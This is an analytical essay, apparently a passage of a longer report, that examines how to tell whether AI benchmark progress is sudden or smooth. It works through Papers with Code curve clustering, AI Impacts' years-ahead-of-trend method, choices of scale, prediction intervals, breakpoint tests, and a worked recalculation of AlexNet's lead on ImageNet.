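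Ott and colleagues tried to find out which curve shapes are common across a whole field. Of the 3,765 benchmarks they took from Papers with Code (1,318 for language and 2,447 for vision), only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. They sorted only record curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the original set. A benchmark can supply several curves because papers may report several metrics for it, so the curves are not independent.

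The invented benchmark in the opening section has four records and would not have qualified. A real benchmark that stayed flat for years and then improved enormously in one step would not have qualified either. The rule favours benchmarks whose record changed often.

The method has five steps:

1. Reverse the metrics for which lower is better, such as error rates, so that every curve rises. More than 80 metrics had conflicting directions in the data, and the researchers settled those by hand.
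2. Give every day a value by carrying the latest record forward until the next one.
3. Rescale each curve so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. Stretch or squeeze each curve to a common length of about 1,200 points.
5. Sort the curves with a self-organising map, a small neural network that holds a few template curves. The program starts with random templates, picks a benchmark's curve, finds the template nearest to it, and moves that template slightly towards it. After 50,000 rounds, each curve goes with the template it most resembles.

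This gave the three groups mentioned earlier: steady growth (460 curves, or 43%), early plateau (378, or 35%) and late burst (241, or 22%). The researchers separately looked for the real curves closest to three ideal shapes. Their ideal burst is −1/*x* as *x* runs from −50 to −1, with about half of its rise in the last of 49 steps.

How the curves were prepared limits what these groups mean. Carrying records forward produces 1,200 values, but a curve with five records still contains only four steps. Rescaling hides the size of the gain, so a benchmark that went from 90.0% to 90.5% can look the same as one that went from 20% to 90%. Stretching hides speed, since a three-month burst fills a quarter of a one-year curve but a fortieth of a ten-year curve. A curve in the burst group therefore made most of its gains late in its recorded life, but those gains need not have been fast or included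 a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

The analyst also chooses the number of templates in such a map in advance. The counts show how the curves divide among three shapes, but a map with five templates would probably have sorted them into five groups.

### A measure that depends on later results

To compare steps across benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues defined the relative improvement of each new record as

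*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous one, *A* is the first result on the benchmark and *M* is the latest. The formula gives the share of all progress so far that came in that step.

In Benenson's table, for example, the CIFAR-10 record rose from 80% to 88.79% in February 2012, a gain of 8.79 points. The relative improvement of that step depends on when someone calculates it.

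| Latest record included | Accuracy | Relative improvement of the February 2012 step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 88.79% | 100% |
| December 2013 | 91.19% | 79% |
| February 2015 | 96.53% | 53% |
| 2017 | 97.28% | 51% |

Later progress made the denominator larger and halved the jump's share, although the 2012 result itself did not change. The share also depends on where the series starts. If the early results missing from Benenson's table are put back, *A* is 78.9%, the previous record is 82.0%, and the jump's share in 2017 drops to 37%. Later results do not affect the percentage fall in error, because it uses only the new record and the one before it.

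Benchmarks with few records also get large relative improvements automatically. The relative improvements on one benchmark always add up to 100%, so they average 50% if it has three records and 10% if it has eleven. The researchers also plotted only the largest value when several results for one task fell in the same month, so busy months tend to show larger jumps.

Both effects bear on their finding that relative improvements in language tasks were modest until 2018, and that large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems may have had a boost while benchmarks still had room for improvement. The boost may well have been real, but researchers also set up many new language benchmarks in those years, and new benchmarks with few records would produce some clustering even without a boost.

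### How complete were the data?

Ott and colleagues estimated how many records Papers with Code had missed. They drew 20 datasets at random, ten for language and ten for vision, and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers, and 14 (3.84%) reported a result that was the best at the time. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain records. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, so they estimated that it covered about a third of them.

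The estimate is rough. They chose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin applies to shares near one half and is larger than the 3.84% they were measuring. A standard 95% interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, which puts the coverage between a fifth and a little over a half. Their description also doesn't make clear whether the site already had any of the 14 papers. If it had none of them, the total is about 386 papers and the coverage is a quarter.

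They thought this was enough for studying benchmarks in aggregate, and it probably is for questions such as how many benchmarks are active. Missing results distort single curves more. Suppose a record improved nine times, cutting the error by 5% each time, and a tracker has only every third result. Its curve shows three falls of 14% and looks much lumpier than the real one. The missing results are probably spread unevenly, since popular benchmarks are likely to have better coverage than obscure ones.

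A series with more points makes it possible to tell whether a step is unusual. In *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Across 25 categories, the size of each improvement followed a regular mathematical pattern (a power law) in the number of earlier records, so the group could predict the next improvement better than by assuming there would be none. It described machine learning benchmarks as the more difficult case.

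### What a gap can mean

A stretch without a new record may mean that attempts failed, that nobody tried, or that somebody succeeded and the tracker doesn't list the result.

The news site The Decoder made this mistake in *Are we running out of AI benchmarks*, its article on an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,688 benchmarks. Only 66% of them had more than three results at different dates, so the site concluded that the remaining third went unused and were therefore useless. But a benchmark with few rows in a tracker that misses most records may have had many users.

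One chart by Ott and colleagues doesn't separate the first two explanations. For each year, it puts every benchmark in one of four classes, and one class contains both benchmarks with no results and benchmarks whose results set no record. Many language benchmarks are in that class from 2019, and the chart can't show how many people were still trying. Another class holds benchmarks with no results from a given year onwards. It was largest in 2021, which the researchers attribute partly to the end of their data. A gap at the end of a series is hard to interpret because the next result may not have come out yet.

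Results below the record help show whether a gap between records reflects failed attempts or a lack of attempts. If twelve papers in two years scored just under the record, people were trying. If a tracker lists none, it may have kept only the record-setting results, so the next step is to search papers that cite the dataset. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, also argue that results below the record capture an important part of research activity.

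If people are still trying to improve their scores, a plateau may mean that the test leaves little room for improvement. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and distinguished stagnation from saturation. A benchmark is stagnant if chance could explain the differences between the top systems, and it is saturated if those systems are also near the highest score the test allows. Scores on a stagnant benchmark may start to rise again when a new kind of system arrives.

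Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise. If *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the top systems are nearly tied. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that very large tests do not dominate, which means they treat this test as if it had only 100. The standard error is then 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points, *R* is 4.5 and the index is practically zero.

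Their own check showed the same sensitivity. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class with the full test size, although their order changed little. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks counted as saturated, but that share depends heavily on the square root. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so by itself it can't distinguish a benchmark with no room left for improvement from a field that has stopped improving.

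### Who was working on the benchmark

The number and kind of people working on a benchmark also affect its curve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues analysed around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code, including CIFAR-100. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using more than shared authorship, and compared the communities' activity with jumps in the record. Communities that mixed universities and companies, spanned several institutions and kept returning to a benchmark were more likely to improve the record. According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study, most of these communities combined American or Asian universities with large technology companies such as Google or Facebook.

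So a burst after a flat stretch may come from a new method, or from a persistent and well-funded group that has started working on the benchmark. The study's data can't separate the two, since groups may persist because they succeed. The study also describes an improved record as a watershed for many community members, which suggests that jumps affect who works on a benchmark afterwards. Its results apply only to the 25 benchmarks, and the researchers chose popular ones, where a gap is least likely to mean that nobody tried.

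For an early benchmark, someone can do a rough version of this check by hand. They can list the institutions behind each result and see whether the big step came from a group that had published on the benchmark before.

### Years with hardly any data

Ott and colleagues used results from 2008 to mid-2021, but the data are sparsest for the years before AlexNet, when hand-engineered methods still led. The number of benchmarks only began to rise in 2013, and growth sped up in 2017 and 2018. In 2020 there were 432 active language benchmarks and 1,100 active vision benchmarks. AI Watch's *AI research risks and opportunities continuously chasing breakthroughs* (2021), a European Commission summary of the study of 25 benchmarks, dates the boom in benchmarking to 2016.

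Comparing step sizes between the two periods is unfair if results were published more often in the later one. If the error on some task fell by 2% a month throughout, with two results a year before 2013 and one a month afterwards, the average step would shrink from 11% to 2%. A reader could easily conclude that progress had been lumpy and became smooth once neural networks took over, when only the number of papers had changed. A fairer test would thin out the later results to two a year before comparing the steps.

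The 241 bursts are evidence that late surges are fairly common on benchmarks from the deep learning era. But in all three groups, few curves can contain enough early results to show the change from hand-engineered methods to neural networks. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, but that label describes the whole curve up to 2021 and does not rule out an unusual step near its beginning.

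For the early years, someone has to search the papers for missing results, as with CIFAR-10, and nobody knows how many are still missing for the other benchmarks.

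## What trend and what scale should a new result be measured against?

Even with a complete list of early results, deciding what the next result should have been requires choosing a comparison trend and a scale. Either choice can make an ordinary step look like a leap or hide a real one. AI Impacts published its rules for choosing both, so its procedure is a good one to examine.

### From a list of records to a number of years

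Researchers first choose a metric, and that choice can determine whether progress looks smooth or sudden. For example, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar.

Next they choose the shape of the comparison trend. They treat it as linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year) unless it is very clearly something else, and they lean towards exponential when in doubt. They also choose where the trend starts, which need not be the first record. If a metric barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they may compare a 1992 result with a straight line drawn from 1967. The yearly rate is the average progress between the first and last records in the chosen stretch. The lead is then

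years ahead = (new record − last record) / yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had averaged two units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed puts the result 95 years ahead. On an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records. If the record had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at 600, the lead would be 81 years.

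AI Impacts reports results that are at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and calls leads of at least 100 years large. It considers a result only if there are at least two earlier ones, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with. It also excludes results when its researchers suspect that earlier data are missing. If they know only that a record was broken between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015, which lengthens the time since the previous record and makes the lead smaller.

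After a leap, they keep the old, slow trend for one more result and switch to a faster one only at the third point. This rule greatly affects the result for the superconductors mentioned in the opening section. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so the 1987 material's 140-year lead corresponds to a step of nearly 60 degrees. At 5.7 degrees a year, the pace AI Impacts gives for the period after the change, the same step would be about nine years ahead and would go unreported. Nobody could have known the new pace in 1987, so the slow trend is fairer for judging whether the result was surprising. But two discontinuities in two years are probably best treated as one change of pace.

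The last step is to judge whether a discontinuity is robust. A researcher decides this case by case, without a formula, and a result fails if the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend.

### What the project found, and where it looked

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. They came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. Ten events, including the *Great Eastern*, the first nuclear weapons and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, were robust and more than a century ahead of at least one trend. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, were robust but less than a century ahead. The remaining 48 were not robust.

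The sample is skewed towards leaps because of how the researchers searched. They collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, the bounty, and Google image searches for graphs with sudden rises. They had not started or had not finished examining about fifty of these. AI Impacts therefore describes its frequencies, such as the 32% of trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, as something like an upper bound.

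The frequency of discontinuities also varied greatly with the kind of metric. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and they account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a gin can clean, and they had only two discontinuities in total, neither large. An error rate on a benchmark seems closer to the second kind. If so, the project's overall frequency is too high a starting estimate for benchmarks, though six trends are very little evidence.

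Measuring leads in years also makes a small step count as many years where progress is slow, and a huge step count as few years where progress is fast. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), the Royal Navy's *Brittania* of 1762 was ten years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity, yet it was only 3.4% larger than the *Royal George* of 1756. If the error on a benchmark falls by a fifth every year, a system must remove nearly 90% of the remaining error in one step to be ten years ahead. The ten-year threshold is therefore much easier to cross for wooden warships than for image recognition. Neither of the project's two AI trends crossed it, but this is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it may sound.

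### One ship against several trends

The *Great Eastern* shows how much the answer can depend on the trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This seems reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, compared with 3,759 for the navy's *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, in builder's old measurement, which estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width.

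AI Impacts puts the ship 416 years ahead of an exponential trend. The first four rows below apply the same formula to warships in AI Impacts' own list, with the *Duke of Wellington* as the last record before 1858. (A slightly larger warship from the years between would change them little.)

| Comparison trend | *Great Eastern* ahead by |
|---|---|
| straight line from 1804 | about 745 years |
| exponential from 1701 | about 390 years |
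| exponential from 1804 | about 210 years |
| exponential from 1839 | about 120 years |
| hyperbola (AI Impacts' figure) | 11 years |

Warships grew faster as the nineteenth century went on, so starting the trend later makes it steeper and the ship's lead smaller. All four leads are still over a century, and the ship would count as a large discontinuity by any of them.

On a hyperbolic trend, by contrast, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts noticed that one divided by the cube of the warships' tonnage fell in a fairly straight line, which reached zero in about 1869. On that trend, ships of any size were due by 1869. The *Great Eastern* appeared in 1858, so it could be at most 11 years early, and a ship a hundred times larger would have had nearly the same score. (For displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes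 aside, the figures are 407 years on the exponential trend and 13 on the hyperbola.) The 11 years therefore mostly reflect how close the curve was to a prediction that could not come true, and are not evidence that the ship was unremarkable. AI Impacts itself says that real ships must have left the hyperbola before long.

Fitting a hyperbola also removes every discontinuity from the navy's own series, where the usual shapes give eleven for tonnage and six for displacement, or 17 of the project's 88. Grace noticed a similar pattern across the whole collection. Ten trends looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten contained discontinuities, while the 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of the project's discontinuities probably come from smooth curves whose shape its rules do not allow for.

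Nuño Sempere, who investigated the same ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, avoided the choice by measuring how long its record stood. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, a little under twice the length of its predecessors, and no ship exceeded that length until 1899, which he calls a discontinuity of 41 years. This measure needs no comparison trend, but it depends on what later shipbuilders wanted to build, and nobody could have calculated it in 1858. A benchmark record can be measured the same way, but how long it stands depends on how many people are still trying to beat it.

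### Raw error, logarithm and reciprocal

The scale decides which steps count as equal. On a raw scale, every percentage point of error counts the same. On a logarithmic scale, every halving does. The reciprocal, one divided by the error rate, is the number of images a system handles per mistake, so on that scale every extra image counts the same. In an invented benchmark whose error halves each year, progress looks different on each:

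| Year | Error rate | Fall in points | Halvings | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | 1 | 20 |

Progress is slowing on the raw scale, steady on the logarithmic scale and speeding up on the reciprocal scale. Grace's warning about apparent slowdowns is based on this effect, which she illustrated with chess. Each time a program's speed doubles, it can examine twice as many positions, but its Elo rating rises by a roughly fixed amount and it sees only a little further ahead.

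She did not think the choice was arbitrary. A point gained at 90% accuracy arguably makes translation software much more useful than a point gained at 30%, though the raw percentage is often the most intuitive scale. To forecast whether self-improving AI would accelerate, she suggested measuring progress in the same units as the effort put into it. AI Impacts looked for a scale on which ordinary progress would plausibly be a straight line. Its researchers thought that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% must be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so they preferred the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error to the raw error.

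A change of scale also changes the size of a leap. The CIFAR-10 record of February 2012 shows by how much. With the missing early results put back, the error fell from 21.1% in 2010 to 18.0% in December 2011, and then to 11.21%. If the 2010 result dates from the middle of that year, AI Impacts' formula gives the following:

| Scale | Earlier yearly rate | Step in February 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
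| raw error | 2.1 points | 6.8 points | 3.1 |
| logarithm | 0.15 halvings | 0.68 halvings | 4.3 |
| reciprocal | 0.54 images per mistake | 3.4 images per mistake | 6.0 |

The lead could be anywhere from two to eight years, always short of ten, depending on when in 2010 the first result appeared. AI Impacts might also have excluded the result, because its researchers leave out cases where they expect earlier data to be missing.

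A logarithmic scale gives more weight than the raw scale to progress made at low error, and a reciprocal scale gives more still. The newest result has the lowest error, so its lead is always smallest on the raw scale and largest on the reciprocal. AlexNet's lead on ImageNet, for example, is three years on the raw scale, four on the logarithmic and six on the reciprocal. Quoting only one of these figures means choosing, perhaps without noticing, how impressive the result will look.

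Whether a result looks like a leap can depend on the scale. Sempere studied the record time for travelling around the Earth, which Yuri Gagarin cut by 31 hours in 1961. On a linear scale, the record had been falling by 6.1 hours a year, so Gagarin made about five years of progress in four years, putting him one year ahead of the trend. On a logarithmic scale, he was 27.5 years ahead, because he halved the time more than four times over, and each halving had previously taken seven or eight years. The logarithmic scale is clearly better here because, as Sempere points out, the linear trend would soon have predicted negative travel times.

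Some published measures are already logarithmic. Constantin notes that this is true of Elo ratings, where each 400 points multiplies the expected ratio of scores between two players by ten. Chess programs gained 50 points a year, which raised their ratio against a fixed opponent by about a third each year. That straight line will look smoother than a chart of image accuracy in percent, partly because of the units.

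### Constantin's plots before and after

In the first version of *Performance Trends in AI*, published in 2017, Constantin plotted ImageNet accuracy as a percentage. Accuracy rose dramatically from 2012 and then levelled off, so she concluded that image recognition was slowing down. She corrected this after someone pointed out that gains in accuracy must shrink as it nears 100%. She then plotted the same results as the negative logarithm of the error rate, which showed roughly linear progress from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012.

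She then drew the same kind of plot for six image benchmarks, using results that volunteers had collected. All of them rose, with the possible exception of MNIST, and some were clearly straight. The logarithm removed the plateau but not the 2012 leap. She judged both by eye and set no threshold in years for a "discontinuity", so her claim does not contradict AI Impacts' finding that the lead was only a few years. Most of the points in her later plots come from deep learning, so the straightness of those plots is decent evidence that progress was steady once neural networks had taken over, but not much evidence about the change from the older methods.

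MNIST is the exception, and whether its progress looks flattening, slowing or steady depends on the choice of scale. Constantin wrote in the essay that the error had halved in five years, from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4%, and had then taken twenty years to halve again. The trackers date the later record of 0.21% to 2013, so the second halving took about ten years. That is still a slowdown on a logarithmic scale, but not on the reciprocal scale. The best system went from about 143 images per mistake in 1998 to 250 in 2003 and 476 in 2013, a gain of 21 a year in the first period and 23 a year in the second.

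### Catching up does not count

AI Impacts calculates a new result's lead by subtracting the years since the last record from the years of progress the result represents. A jump after a long gap therefore has a lead of zero if it only delivers the progress expected over that gap. In the earlier example, a record of 600 units had been growing by two units a year. If nobody improves it for twenty years and then a system reaches 640, the 40-unit gain equals twenty years of expected progress. The result is exactly on trend, even though a chart would show a long flat line followed by a sudden rise.

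The rate stays at two units a year because AI Impacts measures it only up to the last record, which excludes the flat years that follow. Suppose instead that the records had risen from 580 to 600 in the ten years before the pause, and that someone averaged progress over all thirty years. The rate would then be two-thirds of a unit a year, and the 40 units, arriving all at once, would be 60 years ahead. Both calculations are sound. Measuring up to the last record compares the result with where the field would have been if it had never stalled, while averaging over all thirty years compares it with what someone watching the stall would have expected.

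Whether a new benchmark result should be measured against the old trend depends on whether anyone was trying to improve the benchmark during the flat years. If nobody was, the old trend is a reasonable guide to what was possible. If many groups were, the return to trend is itself notable, but a lead of zero over the trend would not show it. Some of the late-burst curves that Ott and colleagues found may well be catch-ups of this kind.

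### Putting a margin around the trend

A lead in years doesn't show how much results normally vary. A prediction interval accounts for this variation by giving a range that should contain the next result with a stated probability if the old process continues. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates such intervals for the costs of 53 technologies. It models the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's plus a constant trend and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the range widens with time. The best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which is also how AI Impacts calculates its rate.

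If *K* is the typical size of a shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is *K*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). The *τ* term comes from new shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from estimating the drift on limited data.

If the winners of a yearly contest had errors of 30%, 25%, 22% and 18%, extrapolating on a logarithmic scale puts the next winner at about 15.2%, with a 95% interval of 12.6% to 18.3%. A winner at 10% would be well outside that interval, so something unusual would probably have happened. By AI Impacts' formula, however, that winner would be only two and a half years ahead of the trend, which is too little to report.

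In a slow and erratic field, the two methods disagree in the opposite direction. If a metric improves by 1% a year on average but single years commonly differ from that by ten percentage points, one fairly good year puts it ten years ahead of trend but still well inside the interval. The robustness judgment is an informal way to catch such cases, which probably make up many of the 48 events that failed it.

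The interval would be a better test for early benchmarks if they had enough data. In the example, the 95% interval for the fourth contest, calculated from the first three, runs from about 10% to 34%, which excludes almost nothing. Two contests give only one change, which is not enough to estimate the usual variation. AI Impacts' minimum of two earlier results is therefore enough to fit a trend but not to estimate how reliable it is. Farmer and Lafond's series were often only 15 or 20 points long, so they pooled all the technologies and assumed that the same kind of random process drove each one. Someone could try the same with benchmarks, preferably using the best result of each year. Farmer and Lafond's model does not fit a state-of-the-art curve as it stands, because it lets costs rise as well as fall, while a record can never get worse.

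### Testing for a break

Analysts use breakpoint tests to find when a trend changed. The simplest, the Chow test, compares one straight line fitted to the whole series with two separate lines, one fitted to the data before a chosen date and one to the data after. If the two lines reduce the error by more than chance would explain, the trend probably changed at that date.

If the analyst picks the break date after looking at the chart, the test will find breaks too easily. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems judge research experiments, includes a test that accounts for this. The test tries every date that leaves at least three models on each side and keeps the one with the strongest result. It then repeats the search on 3,000 artificial series, made by reshuffling the errors around a single line, to see how often a series with no break would look as convincing. The Bai–Perron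 method estimates the number of breaks as well as their dates. *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (2026) applies it to yearly measures of how evenly matched motor-racing teams are, with a separate starting level and slope for each period.

Such a test lets both the level and the slope change, so it can detect either a single leap followed by the old pace or a lasting change of pace. The analyst has to compare the two lines to tell which occurred. The test would probably not detect a break at a lone outlier like the *Great Eastern*.

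Two points determine a straight line, so checking the fit takes at least three points on each side of a suspected break. One software package, described in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), requires at least 10 observations for the Bai–Perron method and 20 for the Chow test. Apart from MNIST, the early image benchmarks have far fewer than either. Longer series exist for recent AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built one by placing 38 benchmarks on a common scale.

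Confirming a break also takes later results, so nobody could run the test on the day a record appeared, whereas a lead in years or a prediction interval needs only earlier results. The test compares the fit of two straight lines with the fit of one, so a curve that bends gradually can also produce a significant break. The warships' tonnage would very likely have produced one on a logarithmic scale, although AI Impacts could fit the whole series with one smooth hyperbola.

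## Was AlexNet a jump on ImageNet?

AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest is probably the best-known candidate for a sudden leap by a neural network. AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of trend, using three yearly results and a short calculation, so anyone can redo the estimate and see how much it depends on each number.

### The contest results

Russakovsky and colleagues give the best top-5 error for every contest up to 2014, and ImageNet's results page for 2015 adds one more winner.

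| Contest | Best top-5 error | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | hand-engineered |
| 2011 | 25.8% | hand-engineered |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) | convolutional network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | convolutional network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | convolutional network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | convolutional network |

The first three results come from three different tests, because the organisers changed some categories in 2011 and again in 2012. After that they kept the test images fixed.

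AlexNet appears in the official results under its team name, SuperVision. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million weights that took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. The team's entry with 16.4% error averaged five such networks, trained only on the contest's images. Its entry with 15.3% error added two networks that were first trained on a larger ImageNet release. The paper's abstract compares the 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, so about one percentage point of that gap comes from the two extra networks and their extra data. The 16.4% figure is better for a curve that tracks progress in methods, and AI Impacts used it.

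### Redoing the calculation

The earlier trend consists of a single step. The best error fell by 2.4 points between the 2010 and 2011 contests, and AlexNet then cut it by another 9.4 points. At the old rate, 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. One year had passed since the 2011 contest, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead. The same steps on the other two scales give:

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of old progress | Years ahead |
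|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| logarithm | 0.128 halvings | 0.654 halvings | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| reciprocal | 0.33 images per mistake | 2.22 images per mistake | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures round to the three, four and six years that AI Impacts published. The 15.3% entry would have been 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years ahead. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had little evidence, and called the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

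### What the calculation could have found

AI Impacts did not publish the figures that follow. They come from putting other numbers into its formula.

No system in 2012, including AlexNet, could have been a ten-year discontinuity in raw error. Being ten years ahead required eleven years of progress at the old rate, because one year had already passed. At 2.4 points a year, that is 26.4 points, and only 25.8 points of error were left. A system that labelled every image correctly would have been 9.75 years ahead.

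A ten-year lead was possible on the other two scales, but barely. AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, a cut of 62% in one year, or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale, a cut of 48%. The largest cut in any contest up to 2015 was 47%. If the 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, had arrived a year early, it would have been 13 years ahead on the reciprocal scale but only eight on the logarithmic one.

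The result is also very sensitive to the 2011 score, which determines both the old rate and the starting point for AlexNet's gain. The next table shows the result when that score is one point higher or lower and everything else stays the same.

| Best error in 2011 | Ahead on raw error | Ahead on logarithm | Ahead on reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
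| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

If the 2011 winner had done one point worse, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold on one of AI Impacts' two preferred scales. If the winner had scored 27.3%, AlexNet would have passed it on all three scales. The effect is lopsided because a worse 2011 score lowers the earlier rate of progress, and the formula divides by that rate.

An error of one point is too large to come from the chance selection of test images, because with 100,000 images the standard error of a score like 25.8% is about 0.14 points. But a change of categories could easily move the scores by a point, and so could one strong team's decision whether to enter.

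### The same calculation on one fixed test

The AlexNet paper compares systems on the same test images, which avoids the problem of the changing categories. The organisers had released the correct labels only for the 2010 test, so Krizhevsky and colleagues did most of their experiments on that version. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best hand-engineered system published since had 25.7%, and their own network had 17.0%.

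If those results are a year apart, AlexNet's lead is 2.5 years on raw error, 3.5 on the logarithm and 4.8 on the reciprocal. These leads are slightly smaller than AI Impacts' figures but support the same conclusion, which suggests that the changes of category did not create the result. The 17.0% also comes from a single network, not an average of five. But public labels protect less against tuning to the test than the contest's hidden labels, and there are still only two points before AlexNet.

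The conference's online record of the AlexNet paper still carries an older abstract, which gives the error as 18.9%. A tracker that scraped abstracts would pick up that figure and put AlexNet's lead on raw error at 1.7 years instead of 2.5.

### What each reader meant by a jump

Others saw a much clearer jump in the same contest. Constantin wrote in 2017 that deep learning was clearly a discontinuous advance over other algorithms in image recognition. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the entries by method and says that the one or two deep learning attempts in 2012 were so far above the apparent ceiling of the older techniques that nearly everyone had switched a year later. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" but also describe a "steady reduction of error every year".

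| Reading | Sense of "jump" | Point of comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | lead over the earlier trend | winners of 2010 and 2011 | three to six years ahead |
| Constantin, 2017 | gap between methods | other algorithms | clearly discontinuous |
| Entropic Thoughts | gap between methods, then fast adoption | ceiling of the older techniques | far above it |
| LeCun, 2013 | surprise | expectations of vision researchers | the field was "stunned" |
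| Russakovsky and colleagues | change in which methods win | earlier contests | turning point in a steady fall |

Most of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what each reader is comparing. Constantin is the partial exception, because her corrected essay also finds a discontinuity in the trend itself. A four-year lead on the logarithmic scale is easy to see on a chart that covers seven years.

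If error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, the 2012 winner would have had an error rate of 23.4%. AlexNet did 7.0 points better than that, and the runner-up, at 26.2%, did 2.8 points worse. So nearly three tenths of the 9.8-point gap that impressed people exists because the hand-engineered systems fell short of their own trend.

### Had the older methods stopped improving?

The 2012 runner-up had a slightly higher error rate than the 2011 winner, 26.2% against 25.8%, so without AlexNet the state-of-the-art curve would have been flat that year. ImageNet's official results suggest that methods based on Fisher vectors, which describe an image by how its small patches differ from typical ones, had reached a limit. Three teams used them, and their eight entries had error rates between 26.2% and 27.3%. The runner-up, a Japanese team called ISI, gained only about 0.4 points by combining its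 Fisher vectors with a second kind of feature.

However, the teams' own descriptions suggest that their methods had improved. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system on the validation images. A joint team from Xerox's European research centre and the French institute INRIA reported an improvement of about 2% over the previous year's training strategy. Yet its error in 2012 was 27.1%, higher than the 25.8% with which Xerox had won in 2011.

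The most likely explanation is that the 2012 test was harder. AlexNet's results also suggest this, since a single network got 17.0% of the 2010 test images wrong and 18.2% of the 2012 validation images. If the 2012 test was about 1.2 points harder for everyone, the 2011 winner would have had an error of about 27.0% on it. Hand-engineered systems would then have improved slowly, by a little under a point, and AlexNet's lead on raw error would rise from 2.9 to 3.4 years. This correction is rough because it assumes that the new images raised error equally for hand-engineered systems and networks, and because the teams measured their gains on validation images, which they could also use for tuning.

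### How broad the lead was

AlexNet beat ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 contest, so its large average lead did not come from a few categories that happened to suit it. Its biggest win was on weasels, where its accuracy was 52 percentage points higher, while ISI's biggest wins, on fountains and jigsaws, were by six points. AlexNet still did poorly on some categories, recognising only 31% of ladles.

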